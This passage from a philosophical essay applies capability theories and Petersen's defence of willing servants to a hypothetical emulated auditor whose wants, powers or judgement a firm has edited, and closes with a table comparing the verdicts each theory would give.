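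Schultz-Bergin describes an argument by Adam Henschke, who thinks that disenhancement makes sense only as a way for the meat industry to raise profits while reducing criticism, and concludes that it is unjustified. Schultz-Bergin replies that the people involved may have better motives than the industry. An animal welfare scientist employed by the industry can't close it down, so she may alter the animals because that is the best thing she is allowed to do for them. An engineer at the auditor's firm might likewise think that if someone has to check accounts for sixteen hours a day, it is kinder to make her love it. This defence addresses the engineer's motives, but it takes the sixteen-hour day as given.

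Monsó and Hintze make the same complaint about altering livestock. They agree that Wilbur would be better off than pigs on intensive farms are now, but say he would be worse off than he could be. A pig with ordinary feelings could have a good life if farmers improved his surroundings, and Wilbur never could. They conclude that people should change the farm and leave the pig alone. An animal can therefore be worse off than it could be even if it was never better off.

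Part of Monsó and Hintze's case fits the new worker closely. They think Wilbur's relationships would be superficial, since he would feel the same pleasure with any pig and couldn't grieve for one. They also cite an experiment in which rats on anti-anxiety drugs were far less likely to free a trapped companion, although they would still open a container to get chocolate. The new worker would presumably free a trapped colleague only if her task required it. Wilbur would also be completely docile, whereas farm animals now sometimes escape or refuse to cooperate, which Monsó and Hintze regard as a kind of political participation. The new worker can speak, but she will protest against her own treatment only when it interferes with the accounts.

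Other parts don't fit. Monsó and Hintze speculate that Wilbur couldn't experience "flow", the pleasure of being absorbed in a demanding task, because a task isn't demanding unless it can frustrate or worry you. The new worker still worries about missing invoices and is probably absorbed in her work most of the day. The excuse for altering her is also weaker. Shriver defends altering livestock because the animals are suffering and he doesn't expect people to stop eating them. The auditor whose file the firm copied had a good life, with music and a sister, so the edit didn't relieve any suffering. She could also have given or refused permission to be copied, which livestock can't do.

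### Sesha Kittay

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum discusses Sesha Kittay, the philosopher Eva Kittay's daughter, who has had a profound cognitive disability all her life. Sesha never had the ability to speak or plan her own life, so nobody took it from her. Nussbaum nevertheless measures her by the same list of capabilities as everyone else. By that standard Sesha falls short, and society would owe her any treatment that could bring her up to the threshold.

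*Martha Nussbaum*, a set of university course notes, summarises a comparison between human beings and chimpanzees that best shows the reason for using one list. Suppose that a chimpanzee and a severely disabled human being have the same capabilities, and that both could learn some rudimentary language. Nussbaum thinks language is a frill for the chimpanzee, because chimpanzees flourish among themselves without it, but that the human being needs some access to language to live a dignified life. The species is the benchmark for judging whether a creature has decent opportunities, so a creature can fall short even when another with the same abilities does not.

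By the same reasoning, the new worker lacks something if she makes no friends, whereas a spreadsheet does not. The firm may object that she was never able to care about anyone, but Nussbaum could answer that Sesha was never able to speak and still has a shortfall. Giving Sesha a separate, shorter list of capabilities would remove that shortfall on paper without changing her condition.

The two women lack different things. Nussbaum describes Sesha as affectionate and fond of music, so she has some of the affiliation and play that the new worker lost entirely or never had. The new worker, unlike Sesha, can reason about a fraud involving six subsidiaries. Doctors can't cure Sesha, but engineers could give the new worker a full set of wants, using the original auditor's file as a guide. Nobody designed Sesha's disability or makes money from it.

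If no repair were possible, the new worker would be entitled to opportunities for friendship that she couldn't use, a problem Begon finds in Nussbaum's theory. But others could still treat her with respect, protect her against deletion and refuse to let strangers search her memory, none of which depends on what she wants.

All these verdicts assume that the human list still applies to an edited worker. Someone could argue that a mind with a single want belongs to a new kind of being, which flourishes by checking accounts and for which friendship is optional, as language is for chimpanzees. Neither the new worker nor the auditor whom engineers edited midway would then fall short, though the auditor would still have lost what she used to have. *Justice for Animals*, an OpenGlobalRights review of Nussbaum's book on animals, raises a similar difficulty. If people can change the typical behaviour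 of a species, it becomes harder to tell an unacceptable intrusion into an animal's life from a new condition to which it should adapt.

*Human Nature and the Transhuman* (2023) proposes Nussbaum's approach as a promising way to judge technologies that would transform human nature. The approach can do this only if its standard stays fixed when human nature changes. If the standard changed to match each edit, no edit could leave a worker below the threshold, however much the engineers removed.

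## Whether the verdict concerns welfare, freedom or justice

If the standard stays fixed and an edited worker falls below it in friendship and play, one could conclude that her life is going badly, that she is less free than other people, or that somebody owes her something. All three are true of a man imprisoned for a crime he didn't commit, but they don't always go together. A woman on hunger strike is badly off, though she is free to eat. A man whose neighbour never returned his lawnmower has a claim against the neighbour, though his life is going well and he can do almost anything he likes.

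Which of these conclusions to draw about the auditor depends on the capability theory that someone uses.

### Sen's four measures

Sen would give more than one answer. In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, he looks at people from two perspectives, "neither of which can subsume the other". Well-being is how well a person's own life goes. Agency concerns her goals, whether or not achieving them benefits her. If the unedited auditor reports a client's fraud and loses her job over it, she achieves something she cares about but lowers her well-being.

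Sen also distinguishes what a person achieves from what she is free to achieve. Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* lists well-being achievement, agency achievement, well-being freedom and agency freedom as the four resulting measures. Permanently editing a person's wants affects these measures differently.

The auditor's agency achievement is now close to perfect. Before the edit she had goals she couldn't reach, such as curing her sister. Now her only goal is to check accounts, and she does so all day. Her well-being achievement has probably fallen, because she has lost her friendships and her music, though someone who gave enough weight to her happiness could disagree. Her well-being freedom, which is her capability set, hasn't changed in Sen's model, but it has shrunk if play and friendship partly consist of wanting them for their own sake.

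Agency freedom is the hardest to judge, because Sen writes of what a person "has reason to value". If the auditor's reasons all come from her present wants, she has as much agency freedom as she could use. But perhaps she has reason to sit with her dying sister whether or not she wants to. If so, the engineers have taken away her power to act on one of her best reasons. Sen's wording leaves room for this second reading, and most people would find it hard to believe that her sister's illness stopped being a reason when the engineers edited her.

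The firm could truthfully report that its worker achieves more of her goals than almost anyone alive, and someone could reply, without contradicting the firm, that her life had become poorer.

### A list for governments

Nussbaum's theory has a narrower purpose. According to Robeyns (2016), in *Capabilitarianism*, Nussbaum thinks that people use the capability approach either to compare the quality of lives or to theorise about basic social justice, and her own version does the second. Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, quotes her as saying that its purpose is to establish the "task of government". Her list of ten capabilities sets out what a state should make possible for everybody. It is not meant to be a complete guide to living well, so a person could be above the threshold for all ten and still waste her life.

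When Nussbaum's theory places the auditor below the threshold for friendship, its main conclusion is that she has a claim, primarily against her government, even though a firm did the editing. A Carthusian monk who thinks undivided work is the best way to live could admire her and still vote for a law that restored her ability to make friends. This reduces the insult Begon found in telling people that their lives fall short, but doesn't remove it, because the threshold still marks what a life with dignity requires.

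Robeyns thinks Nussbaum defines the capability approach too narrowly, and one of her criticisms matters for the auditor. Nussbaum treats a focus on capabilities as essential to the approach, but Robeyns points out that all capability theorists look mainly at functionings when they assess infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities. Giving capabilities priority makes sense only if the person can choose among them. When there is strong reason to think she can't, others should support her in choosing or find a steward to choose for her.

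After a permanent wants edit or a judgement edit, it is doubtful whether the auditor can choose in the relevant sense. If she can't, the firm loses its best defence, which is that she is free to spend her evenings as she likes. An evaluator should then look at what she actually does in the evenings, which is check accounts. But Robeyns has in mind people who can't make good decisions for themselves, and the auditor makes excellent decisions about nearly everything except what to live for. A steward who took over her diary and bank account would take away control that she uses well.

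### Capabilities that no one will use

Arneson's claim that unused capabilities are pointless is hard to dismiss in the auditor's case. Capability theorists usually explain the value of an opportunity by the value of what people do with it. If someone will certainly never use an opportunity, giving it to her improves nobody's life, and the money could have helped someone else. The usual reply is that people don't know what they will want next year, but this doesn't apply to the auditor, because the engineers have settled what she will want.

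The objection succeeds against some proposals. Suppose a charity spends a thousand pounds on free evenings and a good cello for the auditor after the wants edit. She puts the cello in a cupboard, and the money is wasted.

However, Arneson's own view of well-being doesn't favour the firm. Begon reports that, in recent work, he holds that what is good for a person doesn't depend on her preferences. If friendship is good for people whatever they prefer, the auditor is badly off without it, however contented she feels. Arneson would then have reason to prefer a reversal to the charity's cello, because a reversal would probably lead to actual friendships. His objection is a reason not to give her opportunities she can't use, but it doesn't show that she lacks nothing.

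An opportunity that does a person no good can also matter as a form of respect. If a government passed a law forbidding one man, and no one else, to marry, and he would certainly never have married anyway, his days would go on exactly as before. Few people would deny that he had a complaint, but it couldn't be that the law had made his life worse.

### Benefits that arrive by themselves

The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a different difficulty, which Begon's article sets out in order to answer. Cohen agreed with Sen that a theory of equality should look at what goods do for people, not just at the goods themselves or the pleasure they give. But he thought "capability" was the wrong name for what goods do, because they also benefit people who don't exercise any capability. A baby gets nourishment from milk without choosing to be nourished. A drip can nourish an adult, and she can stay healthy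 because someone has cleared malaria from her district. Cohen called everything that goods do for people "midfare", which includes their capabilities, the functionings they achieve by their own activity and the benefits they receive passively.

He concluded that capability theorists had two bad options. They could hold that a benefit counts only if the person achieves it herself, which is an absurdly "athletic" picture of well-being. Or they could call living in a district without malaria a freedom, which stretches the word until it no longer implies control over anything.

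Sen replied that he had never meant to propose an athletic view of freedom, and that a person's freedom can grow when something she values happens, even if she did nothing to bring it about. The edited auditor shows the risk of this. She values only her task, and the firm makes sure she does it all day, so on Sen's view she would count as exceptionally free.

Cohen's own position is more favourable to her. Much of what the engineers gave her is clearly midfare, since she did nothing to bring about her contentment. Cohen would count it as a real benefit, and a capability theorist who denied this would be making the mistake he describes. But he also thought equality should mainly be about ensuring that nobody lacks something urgent through no fault of her own. The auditor lacks friends because of what the engineers did to her overnight. Someone who holds Cohen's view can therefore accept that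 the edit made her happier and still support her claim to have her wants back.

### Begon's reply to Cohen

Begon accepts that freedom requires control and that people can benefit passively. She avoids Cohen's choice by treating capabilities as what a just policy should aim to provide, not as the ingredients of well-being. A government can welcome it when luck improves someone's life, but it need not conclude that it may improve people's lives without consulting them. In the malaria case, Begon would have the people of the district decide together whether to clear the disease, even though nearly all of them would say yes. If officials cleared it without asking, the residents would be healthier, but the officials would have failed to treat them as people capable of choosing.

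This reply also meets Arneson's objection, because a policy can have a purpose other than raising well-being. But it will persuade only those who already care about autonomy. Begon acknowledges that she offers no independent argument for valuing autonomy, and that her reply will not convince someone who thinks policy should aim only to make lives go as well as possible.

She also sets three requirements for control. People must choose under proper conditions, their choice must settle the outcome whatever they choose, and it must do so without depending on anyone else's favour.

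For the first condition, Begon borrows a list from Joel Feinberg. The choice should be uncoerced, informed, emotionally clear, free of mistaken reasoning and carefully considered. The auditor's refusal to have the edit to her wants reversed meets all five requirements. Nobody threatens her, she knows what friendship is like, she is calm, her logic is sound, and she is willing to think it over for a week. By Feinberg's list alone, her refusal would be a free choice. But Begon says that she means something closer to Nussbaum's practical reason, which includes critical reflection on one's plan of life. The auditor's case shows that Feinberg's list can't replace that requirement.

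The auditor appears to pass the second condition as well, since we can suppose the firm would let her spend the evening with her sister if she chose to. But Begon says that when a person is free, her choice is satisfied *because* it was her choice. The auditor's choice matches the outcome because the firm first decided that she would check accounts all day, and then had engineers produce a worker who would choose to. This is an inference, since Begon was thinking of obstacles to what people choose and not of where their choices come from, but it seems to follow from her wording.

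The third condition, like Nussbaum's demand for security, counts against the firm even before the edit. In Begon's example, a benevolent dictator's people lack the capabilities for health and education as long as he could take away their hospitals and schools.

Begon discusses the problem that a government can't ask future generations what they want. She thinks present decisions unavoidably limit their options, but says we should try not to leave them with no control in any area of life. A firm that edits a copied file before first running it makes this kind of decision for one future person, and leaves her unable to form her own aims about companionship, leisure or politics. Begon might not call this paternalism, because the firm acts for profit and not because it distrusts the worker's judgement of her own good. It would still be a failure to provide what justice requires.

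### Endorsing one thing and nothing else

Some capability theorists would not separate freedom from well-being as Begon does. Olsaretti (2005), in *Endorsement and Freedom in Amartya Sen's Capability Approach*, answers Cohen with a theory of well-being on which a functioning adds to a person's well-being only if it is valuable and she endorses it. Intropi (2025), in *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom*, calls this a hybrid account because it combines an objective condition with a subjective one. In his example, a lake swim that would be good for someone improves her life only if she has a positive attitude towards it.

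The hybrid account is appealing because it handles cases that simpler theories get wrong. A hedonist would call the auditor well off because she is happy, and a desire theorist would call her well off because she gets what she wants. On a purely objective theory, concerts would improve her life even if she felt nothing at them. The hybrid account is compatible with saying both that the concerts do nothing for her and that she is missing something.

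On this view, after a permanent wants edit, her work counts if checking accounts is valuable, because she endorses it wholeheartedly. Her health probably counts too. Intropi notes that people can endorse something for instrumental reasons, and the auditor is glad that her model runs without faults because faults delay the accounts. Her evening calls to her sister also meet the endorsement condition, since she thinks they make her more accurate, but they fail the value condition because such calls aren't friendship.

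On the hybrid account, her well-being has shrunk from a full life to her work and whatever supports it. Sending her on holiday can't improve it, because she wouldn't endorse the holiday, but restoring her ability to care about things other than accounts could. A powers edit reduces her well-being in the opposite way, because she still wholeheartedly endorses music and her sister's company but can no longer have them.

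Exceptions to the account soften this result a little. The philosopher Joseph Raz thinks that meeting biological needs benefits people whether or not they endorse it. S. R. Clarke goes further and argues that benefits often don't require endorsement, though endorsement increases them and aversion reduces them. The edited auditor isn't averse to music or sunlight, so on Clarke's view a firm that ran her in pleasant surroundings might do her some good without her noticing.

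Olsaretti used her theory to explain why people should have capabilities, and the auditor is a problem for that explanation. Olsaretti argues that people rarely endorse what others force on them, so the best way to secure endorsement is to let them choose freely, with the option of declining. Intropi's example is a flight attendant who exercises because the airline will ground her if she gains weight. She would have exercised anyway, and more willingly. Olsaretti's argument is a claim about how people usually react, and Begon objects that it makes freedom valuable only as a means. If someone found a better way of producing endorsement, such as more effective brainwashing, there would be no reason left to protect the freedom.

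Editing a worker's wants is a better way to produce lasting endorsement than force. Olsaretti anticipated the worry about forced endorsement and replied that we don't know enough to identify the cases in which it would last. That is a reasonable answer for governments dealing with human beings, but engineers who can edit an emulation's wants and check the result do know when the endorsement will last.

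Olsaretti's definition of force doesn't help either. She holds that people are forced to do something when they do it because every alternative is unacceptable, and that people with mixed motives are not forced if they would have done it anyway. Even if the firm threatened to switch the auditor off for idling, she would be working voluntarily by this test, because she would have worked without the threat. According to Begon, Olsaretti's idea of endorsement may even allow for brainwashing and hypnosis.

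Endorsement therefore explains well what the auditor has lost, but not why the firm shouldn't have taken it. If the engineers had made her endorse a rich life, with a garden and six close friends, Olsaretti's theory of well-being would give no grounds for objecting, but a defender of freedom would still want to know who had chosen that life.

### Petersen's willing servants

The philosopher Steve Petersen defends making people who want to serve. His case is the strongest opposition to a capability verdict because he doesn't deny that such servants would matter as much as we do. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, first made the argument, and Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, developed it with the help of an imaginary machine, the Person-o-Matic, which builds a person to order at the push of a button. The argument can be set out in seven steps:

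1. What makes someone a person is how her mind is organised, whatever it is made of, so an artificial person could have full moral standing.
2. Intelligence doesn't dictate anyone's goals. Engineers could build a person who enjoys clean laundry as much as people enjoy a good meal.
3. A slave has to work against her will. Someone who wants to do laundry doesn't, so she isn't a slave.
4. Her wants are as much her own as ours are. Evolution gave us many of our desires, and if it one day produced an exact duplicate of her, nobody would call the duplicate unfree.
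5. Creating her harms nobody, because a person built with other wants would have been someone else.
6. Adding a worthwhile life to the world isn't wrong just because a better life was possible. Otherwise people should stop having children as soon as the machine could make someone capable of higher pleasures.
7. So it is permissible to create her and let her do the laundry.

Petersen accepts obligations that a firm might not like. If everyone stopped wearing clothes and the laundry ran out, we would have to find the worker some dirty clothes. If she reasoned her way out of wanting to do laundry, it would be wrong to make her continue.

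He also excludes the original case of the edited auditor, because his argument covers only people who come into existence with their servile wants. He thinks it plainly wrong to give an existing person such wants against her will. His defence therefore applies at most to the copy whom engineers edited before the firm first ran her, and only if she is a new person. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that even servants created from scratch would have impaired autonomy.

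A capability theorist can accept the fifth and sixth steps and still say that the new worker has a claim. Parents may do nothing wrong by having a child they know will inherit an illness, but the child is still entitled to treatment. Petersen's argument about harm concerns whether to push the button, while the threshold concerns what we owe the person who steps out of the machine. Petersen agrees that we owe her something, but he bases this on what she wants. He could reply that friendship is of no use to someone who wants only clean laundry, which raises Arneson's objection again.

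The best capability-based answer addresses the fourth step. Petersen says that being a person plausibly includes being able to reflect on one's desires and endorse or reject them. He thinks his servants would have this ability, though using it might be as hard for them as giving up food was for Gandhi. The ability is very close to Nussbaum's practical reason, and a judgement edit and a permanent wants edit both remove it. Neither worker is the free person Petersen defends, so his own argument gives a reason to object to both edits.

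A firm could respond by ordering a weaker edit that left a small chance of a change of heart. But Gandhi overcame his hunger because he had other desires that he cared about more, whereas the edited worker has no other desire to help her resist the one she has. To be like Petersen's servants, she would need at least a few wants of her own.

Emulations also weaken Petersen's reply to Aristotle. He grants that an Aristotelian can explain why it would be wrong to engineer human beings for menial work, since human beings have a natural way of flourishing. He says this explanation doesn't extend to robots, because there is no particular way robots are meant to be. But an emulation copies a human mind, so his reply doesn't carry over to an emulated worker.

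Petersen's treatment of Kant is weaker. He offers Kantians a dilemma. If the servant is capable of autonomy, we respect it by letting her do what she wants. If she isn't, we can no more wrong her by having her do laundry than we can wrong a washing machine. The second half gives firms an incentive to destroy a worker's judgement, because the less she had left, the less anyone could wrong her. Nussbaum avoids this problem because she doesn't base dignity on reason alone. Petersen admits that the dilemma is too simple, and he thinks people shouldn't be cruel even to beings without autonomy.

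Petersen's argument about fulfilment is better. Some critics think laundry could never fill a worthwhile life. They appeal to John Stuart Mill's test, which ranks one pleasure above another if people who have experienced both prefer it. Petersen replies that his servant might try Shakespeare and still prefer laundry. The edited copy remembers both accounts and the cello, and she prefers accounts. But the original auditor has the same memories up to that Sunday night, and she would never give up the cello. Mill's test gives opposite answers for two people with the same experience, so it can't show either that the copy's life is unfulfilled or that she has lost nothing.

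Petersen isn't fully confident. He sometimes can't shake the feeling that there is "something ethically fishy" here, though he gives it little weight because gut reactions to unfamiliar people have such a bad record. He also warns that anyone who could build willing servants would have a strong incentive to justify doing so, and that we should keep a wide margin for error while the controversy lasts.

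### The verdicts compared

None of the capability theorists discusses edited emulations, so every verdict in the table is an inference from a general theory. An asterisk marks those that need a further assumption which the theorist might reject. For Sen, the assumption is that a person can have reasons that don't depend on her present wants. For Nussbaum, it is that friendship and play partly consist of wanting them for their own sake. For Olsaretti, the assumptions are that the work of checking accounts is valuable and that someone can endorse aims she can't revise. For Begon, the assumption is that control includes forming aims as well as pursuing them. The table assumes that the wants edit is permanent and that the powers edit leaves the worker's judgement intact.

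| Theory | What it assesses | Wants edit | Powers edit | Judgement edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sen | Well-being and agency, both achieved and open to her | Same options in his model, but less agency freedom* | Fewer options, so less free | Same options, but less agency freedom* |
| Nussbaum | What a government owes her | Owed practical reason, emotions, affiliation and play* | Owed thought, affiliation and play | Owed practical reason |
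| Functionings only | How she actually lives | Worse off, unless her happiness outweighs the rest | Worse off, and probably unhappy | No change at first |
| Olsaretti | Valuable functionings that she endorses | Worse off, with little left except her work* | Worse off, since she endorses what she can't have | No change at first* |
| Begon's control account | What a just policy should secure for her | Owed control over life outside work* | Owed control over music and company | Owed the ability to form new aims* |
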